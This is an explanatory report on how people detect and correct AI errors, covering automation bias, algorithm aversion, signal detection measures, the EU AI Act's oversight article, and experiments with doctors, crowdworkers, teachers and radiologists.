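# Human difficulty in detecting and correcting AI errors: what people learn from feedback that contradicts algorithmic advice

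## What does it mean to detect and correct an AI error?

People who work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to check them. A radiologist looks at the spot that a program has marked on a scan, and a loan officer reads a risk score before approving an application. Lawyers and engineers call this human oversight. It depends on the overseer noticing when the system is wrong and replacing its output with a better judgment. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people do this, at first with cockpit automation, and have found that they often let wrong outputs stand. More recent experiments examine the narrower question of whether people learn to stop believing a system's advice after seeing results that contradict it.

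In this report, an AI error is an output (a label, score, answer or recommendation) that is wrong by some standard independent of the system, such as a biopsy result or an answer key.

### One physician, sixty patients

Suppose a physician is treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. An AI system labels one patient "highly sensitive" to the drug, meaning it should help him more than it helps other patients. She gives him the drug and then learns whether he recovers. The system labels the next patient "lowly sensitive", and she withholds the drug and again learns whether the patient recovers.

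*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) presented doctors with 60 fictitious patients, half with each of two labels. The labels were wrong. In the first of the two experiments, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. The doctors generally kept believing the labels, as lay participants had in similar experiments reported in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025).

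Oversight in such a case involves several tasks, and a person can do one without the others. The physician detects an error when she notices either that one output is wrong, because this patient is no more responsive to the drug than anyone else, or that the whole system is unreliable, because its labels do not predict who benefits. She corrects the error when she replaces the wrong output with a better judgment, either in the decision she makes or in what she believes.

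A person can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. A radiologist who sees a fracture that the software missed has learned very little about how often the software misses fractures. A farmer who knows that a frost forecast is wrong one night in ten still doesn't know whether tonight's forecast is wrong. Either of them may also notice a problem and still follow the system's advice.

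The physician with the 60 patients cannot tell whether any single label is wrong, because her screen shows only the name of the disease and the label, with nothing to check the label against. She can only find out that the labels in general are worthless, and only by watching outcomes accumulate. Vinas and colleagues used two measures to look for correction. They recorded the treatment rate, P(C), which is the share of patients in a category to whom the participant gives the drug. At the end, they also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how well the drug works in each category. The two measures could differ, since a doctor might treat everyone alike out of caution while still believing that the drug works better for one group.

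### Advice, explanation and feedback

A person in this position can receive advice, explanations and outcome feedback. Advice is the system's output, and it usually comes before the decision. An explanation gives reasons for the advice, for instance by highlighting the region of an image that most influenced a diagnosis. It can help a person spot a mistake if the reasons are visibly bad, but it comes from the system or from a tool that analyses the system, so a wrong output can come with a plausible explanation. Outcome feedback comes after the decision and gives the correct answer or reports what happened. The physician received labels and outcomes, but no explanation of the labels and no information about whether anyone had validated the system.

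Outcome feedback that is inconsistent with the AI's output is contradicting feedback, and how much of it a person needs depends on what the output claimed. Suppose a program classifies a mole as benign and the biopsy finds melanoma. One case settles the matter: that output was wrong. (It does not follow that the program is a poor one, since a program that is right 95 times in 100 will produce such cases too.)

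A claim about probabilities is different because a single outcome can't show whether it is correct. The label "highly sensitive" implies that the drug raises this patient's chance of recovery more than it would raise that of a patient with the other label. If he takes the drug and doesn't recover, the label could still be right, because a drug that works well still fails some patients, and if he does recover, it could still be wrong, because he might have recovered anyway. The physician never sees what would have happened if she had made the other choice.

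To test the label she needs a quantity that psychologists of causal learning call the contingency, or delta P:

ΔP = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without the drug)

In the first experiment, the recovery rate in both categories was 0.70 with the drug and 0.20 without it, so ΔP was 0.50. If the labels had been right, ΔP would have been larger for the highly sensitive patients. To see that the labels are wrong, the physician therefore has to compare four recovery rates, with and without the drug under each label. Each patient provides data for only one of these rates. If she gives the drug to every highly sensitive patient, she never observes their recovery rate without it and cannot make the comparison, however many patients she sees.

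In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 70% without it, so ΔP was zero for everyone and the drug did nothing. A person who concludes from such results that the drug works has a causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. The physician must avoid two false beliefs, one about the labels and one about the drug, and the same outcomes are evidence about both.

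### Why catching every error is not enough

The share of AI errors that overseers catch is an incomplete measure of their performance, because overseers can also go wrong by rejecting correct AI output.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Sound reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. A person who rejects all AI advice catches every error, but she also rejects all the advice that is right.

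An invented example shows how much accuracy a doctor can lose by rejecting every AI output. A program reads 100 X-rays and gets 90 right. The doctor reading alone gets 70% right, and for simplicity her chance of being right is the same whether or not the program is. If she accepts every output, she ends with 90 correct readings and has caught none of the ten errors. If she rejects every output and relies on her own reading, she counts as having detected all ten errors but ends with 70 correct readings, because she corrects seven of the errors and gets 27 of the program's 90 correct readings wrong. If the question were yes-or-no and rejecting an answer meant taking the opposite one, she would correct all ten errors but reverse all 90 correct answers, leaving her with only ten correct readings.

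With the same numbers, let *w* be the share of wrong outputs that she sets aside and *r* the share of right outputs that she sets aside. Compared with accepting everything, she gains 10 × 0.7 × *w* = 7*w* correct readings and loses 90 × 0.3 × *r* = 27*r*. Checking increases her number of correct readings only if *w* is more than about 3.9 times *r*. General suspicion is not enough, because it raises both shares together; she has to be able to tell the program's wrong outputs from its right ones.

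If the program were right on only 60 of the 100, she would gain 28*w* and lose 18*r*, so even indiscriminate rejection would leave her better off. How much an overseer should defer therefore depends on how accurate the system is. Researchers use the term "calibration of reliance" for relying on an adviser more when it is accurate and less when it is not. Outcome feedback matters because an overseer who has no other information about a system's accuracy has to learn it from results.

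The lower right cell also includes failed corrections, because a person who rejects a wrong output still needs a better answer to replace it. In the example, the doctor rejects ten wrong outputs but replaces three of them with errors of her own.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Overreliance and underreliance describe what happened in a set of decisions. Two other terms describe tendencies that might have led to those decisions, though writers often use them interchangeably with the first two.

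Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and neglect information that contradicts them. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt, as when the software marks healthy tissue and the radiologist reports a lesion despite contrary evidence in the rest of the scan. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no prompt came, as when the software leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist misses it. Both belong in the lower left cell of the table, provided that the absence of a mark counts as an output. Omissions are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts the radiologist to look again.

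Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject advice from an algorithm when they would accept the same advice from a person, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. The evidence for it is mixed, and some studies find that people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

A single bad decision is not evidence of automation bias or algorithm aversion. A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong label may have had nothing better to go on, in which case she overrelied without being biased. To show automation bias, an experimenter has to present the same events with and without the automated aid and find that people miss things with the aid that they notice without it. Showing algorithm aversion requires holding the advice constant and changing only whether it seems to come from a machine or a person.

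### Origins in automation research

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on the control of industrial processes, argued that automation "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". Designers automate what they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then spends most of the working day watching a process that runs itself, loses practice at controlling it, and has to step in when control is most difficult. Automation can make the remaining parts of a job harder by taking over the easy parts (Bainbridge, quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020). *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) interprets her "irony" as a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it. A person who must catch the rare errors of a mostly reliable AI system is in the same position as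 Bainbridge's operator.

In the 1990s, researchers in aviation and process control named two failures in how people use automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse." They used a third term, "abuse," for when designers and managers automate functions without regard to the effect on human performance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of misuse and one of disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the potential benefits of automation. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), observed that research had found both misuse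 and disuse to be frequent.

Disuse is not always irrational. Parasuraman and Riley traced it largely to false alarms, which become more common when designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and its warning always sounds when the fault is present but also sounds by mistake on 1% of other flights, crews will hear about eleven warnings over 1,000 flights, ten of them false. A pilot who learns from this to ignore the warning is right that it is usually false, but will also miss the real fault.

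The classic experiment on the opposite failure is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In a simulated flight task, it compared people who had a computer to monitor the system and recommend actions with people who had only the instruments. According to a trade magazine account, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of them with the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the unaided group did better.

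Despite that result, the aid was of some use. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA study that compared performance on identical events with and without an aid, found that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it did not err. The study attributed the omission errors to the presence of the aid and rejected a general tendency to complacency as their cause. The aid therefore helped people in the upper row of the table and harmed them in the lower row, and its net effect depends on how often it fails and how serious each failure is.

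### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

European law now gives overseers of some AI systems the task that these experiments examine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. The Article thus separates detection from correction, much as the psychological research does. It also refers to automation bias by name, requiring that overseers be able to remain aware that they may tend to automatically rely or over-rely on the system's output.

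Vinas and colleagues take the Act to mean that AI systems in areas such as healthcare cannot operate autonomously. Article 14 is narrower, requiring that people be able to oversee the system "as appropriate and proportionate". Remote biometric identification is the only use for which it forbids acting on an output until people have confirmed it. Two people must confirm the output separately, with exceptions for policing and border control. The article does not set a rate at which overseers must catch errors, and it has a clause on automation bias but none on people rejecting sound advice.

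*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the clause. The duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on the provider who builds the system, which is a practical difficulty because the hospital or office using the system controls much of what contributes to the bias, such as workload and time pressure.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it. For the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, the date moved to 2 December 2027 from 2 August 2026, the original date given by the National Law Review. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The rules apply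 to high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

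## How do experiments test whether people catch AI errors?

In ordinary work, nobody knows at the time which of an AI system's outputs are wrong, so nobody can count the errors an overseer misses. Experimenters therefore use cases whose answers they already know, or invent both the cases and the system. They can then count the wrong outputs that participants miss, but what the count means depends on what they compare it with.

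### Planted errors and an unaided control group

In the simplest design, participants work through a series of cases, each shown with an AI output, and the experimenter ensures that some of the outputs are wrong. Often the experimenter writes the outputs by hand instead of using an AI, a method that human-computer interaction researchers call "Wizard of Oz". *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decision making, lists eleven papers that used this method. It lets the experimenter control how often the outputs are wrong and in what way, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real system.

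The basic measure is the acceptance rate of wrong advice:

acceptance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

On its own, this rate overstates the AI's influence, because some people would have made the same error without it. Suppose a program reports a fracture in a healthy wrist and 60% of doctors agree. If 25% of a control group reading the same X-ray unaided also report a fracture, the advice accounts for only the other 35 percentage points. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulation, the unaided group served as this control.

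A control group shows how many people the advice misled, but not which ones. To identify them, some experimenters have the same people judge the same cases with and without the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets, five of which used this design. Neither design shows why a person accepted a wrong output. Someone assessing an X-ray, for example, may never have looked at the image, or may have looked and trusted the program over their own judgement.

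### Answer, advice, revised answer

The judge-advisor design measures how advice changes each person's answer. The participant (the "judge") answers a question, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, used this design with UK general practitioners. The doctors read descriptions of hypothetical patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer and estimated each patient's risk. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator available in British surgeries, and could revise their own.

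When the answers are numbers, researchers usually report the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

A doctor who puts the risk at 10%, sees an estimate of 30% and settles on 15% has moved a quarter of the way to the estimate, so her weight of advice is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The value is negative if she moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if she overshoots it. If her first answer is close to the advice, the denominator is small and a slight revision can produce a very large value, so researchers usually cap the result.

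Psychologists often read a weight below 0.5 as a sign that people take too little advice. According to Pálfi and colleagues, this is because averaging the two estimates gives the most accurate answer if the adviser is a random member of the same population as the judge. An AI system may be much more or less accurate than its user, so 0.5 is not the right target for AI advice. The weight of advice also doesn't show whether anyone caught an error. If the true risk is 12%, the doctor's revision from 10% to 15% made her answer worse, and if it is 30%, she should have moved further. To tell whether people catch errors, experimenters have to calculate the weight separately for right and wrong advice.

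The same average weight can also come from very different behaviour. A mean of 0.3 can come from a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from one in which 30% of people adopt it fully and the rest ignore it. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021) therefore recorded first whether participants moved at all, and then how far.

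Asking for an initial answer may change how people use the AI's advice, because they have already studied the case and may want to defend their view. In many workplaces, people see the AI's output first. Some experimenters have one group see the AI's output before answering and another group answer before seeing it. Lai and colleagues list seven papers in which participants made their own prediction first. The AI-first group gives no initial answer, so experimenters can compare only the groups' final answers. If the human-first group accepts fewer wrong outputs, its members may have noticed more errors, or they may just have stuck to their initial answers. The second explanation is more likely if they also rejected more of the correct advice.

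To test for algorithm aversion, other experimenters keep the advice the same and change its apparent source. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked people to date paintings, recognise cities from photographs, spot sarcasm and guess incomes from census data. Half saw advice with an icon of a person, and half saw the same advice with an icon of a computer. The researchers told both groups that the source was 80% accurate. Any difference in how the groups used the advice must therefore come from the label, and the direction of that difference depended on the task.

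This design cannot show whether either group can recognise a wrong output. The "AI" advice in this study was also really the average answer of 25 to 50 people, which the experimenters shifted at random towards or away from the correct answer half of the time, so its errors were largely ones that people make. A real program may fail in stranger ways, which could make its errors easier or harder to catch.

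### Separating skill from suspicion

People can catch a higher share of AI errors either because they are better at spotting them or because they are more suspicious of AI outputs in general. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure these two factors separately in yes-or-no judgments based on imperfect evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for studying people who check AI outputs.

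According to the theory, each output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags every output that arouses suspicion above a threshold. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means she needs fairly strong evidence before she flags an output.

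Both measures come from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, the formulas are those given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act:

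d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer flags 12 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 correct ones. Her hit rate is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 and her false-alarm rate is 8 ÷ 80 = 0.10. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5. She can tell wrong outputs from correct ones moderately well, and she leans towards letting outputs pass.

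Suppose her employer warns her that the system makes mistakes but doesn't describe them. If the warning only makes her readier to flag outputs, each one looks as suspicious to her as before, but she needs less suspicion to flag it, so c falls and d′ stays the same. The table shows what happens if her threshold moves to the midpoint, and what might happen if the employer had instead taught her to recognise the system's typical errors.

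| | Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | Correct outputs flagged (of 80) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After a general warning | about 16 | about 18 | 1.5 | 0 |
| After learning what the errors look like | 16 | 8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

After the general warning, she catches about four more errors but also flags about ten more correct outputs, so the number of outputs she judges correctly falls from 84 to about 78. An experimenter who counted only the errors caught would conclude that the warning had worked. Some warnings do raise d′, for instance by making people inspect each case more closely, but experimenters can tell whether this has happened only if they also measure the false-alarm rate.

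An experiment has to include correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which a person sees 25 familiar faces and says "yes" to all of them. That person scores 100%, but so would someone who remembers none of the faces and always says "yes." Similarly, if a study shows only wrong outputs, a reviewer who rejects everything scores as well as one who can recognize errors.

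Overall accuracy is not a safe substitute for the two measures. Wixted compares a person with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 with another whose rates are 0.98 and 0.50. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both. The second person is less accurate because they say "yes" more readily, not because they are worse at telling the two cases apart.

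The formulas fail when a reviewer catches every error or none, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which turns 20 hits out of 20 into 20.5 ÷ 21, or 0.98. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this correction. Having few errors to catch is a harder problem, because a participant who sees only five wrong outputs can have only six possible hit rates, so her d′ is a rough estimate.

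### Designs that test learning

Experimenters can run all of these designs without telling participants whether they were right, but they have to reveal the answers to find out whether people learn when to distrust a system. In the most direct test, two groups see the same cases and advice, but only one group sees the correct answer after each decision. If that group comes to accept less wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, the feedback has helped it tell the two apart.

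However, the answers may have taught participants about the task instead of the AI. A doctor who sees 50 biopsy results gets better at reading scans, so she might catch more of a program's errors without having learned anything about the program. A group that receives the same feedback but no AI advice would show how much of the improvement comes from learning the task. If feedback has no effect, the conditions for learning may have been poor. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that feedback helps people learn when it is accurate and prompt and when the cases contain features that predict the answer.

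Few experiments give participants outcome feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues, citing the 2023 version of a survey by Lai and colleagues, report that 6 of its 124 studies (5%) did so. (The 2021 version also lists six such papers but covers only "over 80" in total.) Berger, Burton and colleagues also checked the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI performance. Ten had at least one condition with outcome feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. None of the 74 experimentally compared feedback with no feedback. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials without practice or feedback. Most of this literature therefore describes people who had little chance to learn how good the system was.

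Psychologists who study learning often use another design, in which every participant sees outcomes and the experimenter varies what those outcomes imply. Vinas, Blanco and Matute's 60-patient task uses this design. In an older experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, described by Pálfi and colleagues, people answered general-knowledge questions with either a good or a poor adviser. Nobody told them which kind they had, so they had to infer it from the correct answers. Gardner and Berry had students choose drug doses for simulated intensive-care patients and watch how the patients' blood pressure and heart rate responded. In such tasks, experimenters can follow choices from trial to trial and ask at the end what participants believe about the adviser or the treatment.

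A single outcome gives more information about the advice in the quiz than in the 60-patient task. Because everyone receives feedback, these tasks cannot show what people would have believed without it. When outcomes depend on participants' choices, two people in the same condition may also see different evidence, so the experimenter has to check what each person saw before judging what that person should have learned.

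A final design removes the AI partway through. Suppose a program consistently calls a certain kind of dark mole benign when it is malignant. One group classifies moles with the program and then classifies new ones alone, while a comparison group works alone throughout. If the former users then misclassify more of the dark moles than the comparison group does, they have adopted the program's error. Acceptance rates cannot show this, because a person may accept the program's advice only to save effort, whereas in the last phase there is no advice to accept. The design requires the program's errors to follow a pattern that people could learn. Experimenters must also test the same people again later to find out how long the effect lasts.

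### What an error-catching rate depends on

The same reviewer can catch very different shares of the errors in two experiments without any change in skill. If she wants to minimise the total cost of her mistakes, her best criterion depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs:

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false flag ÷ cost of a missed error)]

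If the reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 checks 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and earns the same amount for every correct decision, her best c is ln(4) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.9, and she catches only about 9 of the 20 errors. If a missed error costs her four times as much as a false flag, her best c is 0 and she catches about 16. A low catch rate in an experiment with flat payment may therefore be a sensible response to the payment. In many experiments the answers have few consequences, and Lai and colleagues warn that findings about reliance in low-risk tasks may not carry over to high-risk ones.

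The AI's error rate can also determine which way of working looks better. Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks ties. The tie-breaking procedure was correct 10.4 percentage points more often when the AI was right and 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the procedure was more accurate overall. If the AI had been right half the time and these differences had stayed the same, the procedure would have been slightly less accurate than ordinary advice.

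Accepting a wrong output is more worrying when participants could have checked it. In one of the ten datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without help they got 51.1% right, barely better than chance, so they had almost no basis for recognising a wrong answer. A radiologist with time to study a scan can check an answer against it, but Lai and colleagues observe that experts seldom take part in these experiments, even when the task calls for expertise.

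What participants know about the system also matters. In an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, participants knew that the advice was 80% accurate, and their own accuracy without it averaged between 66% and 73%, depending on the task. Someone who knows only those two figures, and can't tell which cases she is likely to get wrong, does best by always following the advice, which means accepting every wrong output. Hullman and colleagues, cited by Berger, Burton and colleagues, object that in some experiments even an ideal reasoner could not have identified the right answer.

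## How often do people let AI errors stand?

The share of AI errors that reviewers let stand varies widely when nobody tells them the right answer. Online workers checking figures against a table missed about one in five garbled numbers. Inexperienced radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion gave the wrong rating four times in five. Reviewers' experience and attitudes explain some of this variation, as do the kind of error and how each experiment measured it.

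### Checking figures against a table

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025; published in the Harvard Data Science Review in April 2026) asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check values attributed to an AI against tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a claim above it such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the claim correct or incorrect. Scope 3 covers emissions from a company's value chain, excluding its own operations and the electricity it buys. The researchers wrote the AI's values themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

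Participants caught 82% of the values with garbled digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or the wrong scope. They caught only 31% of the values that broke the definitions of what counts as a company's emissions, although every screen showed those definitions at the bottom. On a simple average over the four kinds of error (counting wrong year and wrong scope separately), participants let about one error in three stand. They also rejected correct values. Only 21% accepted the AI's correct figure for BlackBerry, which required some knowledge of two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise as correct.

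Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or incorrectly, so rushing does not seem to explain why they missed errors.

The experiment varied three features of the job. The first was the effort of correcting the AI. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged one as wrong. They flagged fewer values, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to flag, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra typing seems to have raised people's threshold for flagging a value without making them worse at telling right values from wrong ones. The higher threshold is still a problem for an employer who cares mainly about missed errors.

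The second feature was the AI's early record. The first three values were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the remaining seven tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. Some participants may also have missed the early errors, which nobody pointed out to them, and so had no reason to become more suspicious.

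The third was a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, which half the participants could win if they were among the most accurate 10%. It did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small and hard to win, or because people were already doing as well as they could.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six survey questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half let fewer errors stand, which made them more accurate overall even though they also flagged more values that were correct.

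Sceptics may not make better reviewers everywhere. The researchers measured attitudes and could not assign them, so something else about sceptical people may explain the result. The task also favoured suspicion, because four of the seven scored values were wrong. Rejecting everything would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting everything. If the AI had been wrong once in twenty values, rejecting more of them might have lowered the sceptics' scores.

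Participants missed 69% of the rule errors, but the experiment had no control group working without the AI, a limitation noted in the paper. The figure therefore overstates the AI's influence by an unknown amount.

### Advice that competes with a first answer

An earlier experiment did record people's answers before they saw the advice. Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, gave 154 people 18 word puzzles online. Participants had to find a word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". They answered, received advice, and answered again. Half the advice was low quality. One group believed the advice came from an algorithm, and the other believed it was the consensus of other people.

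The algorithm group changed 31% of its answers, compared with 18% for the crowd group. It ended with 66.5% of its answers correct, compared with 79.7% for the crowd group. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people follow algorithms more readily than they follow other people, and get more answers wrong as a result.

Their counts suggest that most of this gap existed before anyone saw any advice. In the algorithm group, 171 changes corrected a wrong answer and 52 replaced a right one. In the crowd group, 109 changes corrected a wrong answer and 26 replaced a right one. Undoing those changes shows that about 59% of first answers were right in the algorithm group and 73% in the crowd group. The algorithm group had more wrong answers to change, which explains much of why it changed more. Advice then raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points in the algorithm group and 7 in the crowd group.

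A smaller difference remains, with people who thought the advice came from an algorithm giving up about 6% of their correct first answers, compared with 3% in the crowd group. Even if bad advice caused all of those changes, the algorithm group would have abandoned only about one correct answer in nine when the advice was bad. A correct answer to a word puzzle is easy to stick with because, unlike most professional judgments, it is easy to check. Anyone who has found "cheese" can see that it fits all three words.

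### Teachers and an unfair grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece on a task they do every week. Each teacher reviewed one piece of student work in their own subject. The work already had a score of 5 out of 10, and a list beside it marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out.

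Each teacher saw one of four versions, chosen at random, all showing a grade of 5. In two versions this grade was too harsh, because four of the five answers were correct and the fair grade was 8. In the other two it was too lenient, because only one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. The versions also differed in whether they said a colleague or an AI system had given the 5. The teacher then entered a grade.

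The researchers' measure, the grading fairness gap, is the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 alone would have a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully would have a gap of 0.

| | Score labelled as a colleague's | Score labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh score (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
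| Lenient score (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label widened the average gap by 0.20 points. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county raised the estimate to 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

The larger failure in these figures has little to do with AI, although the 22% has attracted the most attention. Even when teachers believed that a colleague had given the harsh score, the average gap was nearly half of the original three-point error. Lenient scores left larger gaps under both labels. No group graded the same work without a suggested score, so some of this may reflect the teachers' own marking habits, such as a reluctance to give anyone a 2.

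Goulas and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what teachers infer about the grader from the grade. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou as saying, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Teachers don't read generosity that way, so they are readier to overrule a generous machine. To test this explanation, the researchers asked teachers, after they had graded, to rate the grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasons. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each rating. For harsh scores, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap.

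This explanation is less well supported than the finding it is meant to explain. Teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing a grade, so those who left the 5 unchanged may have rated that ability highly to justify their choice. The paper is also inconsistent on the central point. It interprets the result for harsh scores as showing that the AI seemed more competent than the colleague, yet it reports that teachers rated the colleague's ability higher in both scenarios, though by a smaller margin when the score was harsh.

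The label may also do harm when an AI is too generous. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on lenient scores runs from −0.63 to 0.41, which includes the 0.30 found for harsh scores. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient scores, which is better evidence of an asymmetry than finding a significant effect for only one of them.

The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, held a master's or doctoral degree, taught humanities or described themselves as good with technology. In each of these groups, it widened the gap for harsh scores by 0.44 to 0.53 points. The effect was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less at ease with technology. Monash Business School presents this as evidence that the most capable users of AI are the most likely to defer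 to it. The paper's own claim is more cautious because the confidence intervals overlap for some of the comparisons. The crowdworkers who liked AI also let more errors stand, but people can be comfortable with technology without favouring AI, and most of these teachers were lukewarm about letting AI grade.

Other work has found no difference between the labels. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had.

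### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The largest effects come from medical imaging. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten categories were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

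| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The left-hand column shows how radiologists did with correct advice. Without any advice they would presumably have scored in between, so the drop reflects the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the readers less careful, but every reader saw them, so there is no comparison group to measure their effect. Three correct values at the start had no such effect on the crowdworkers.

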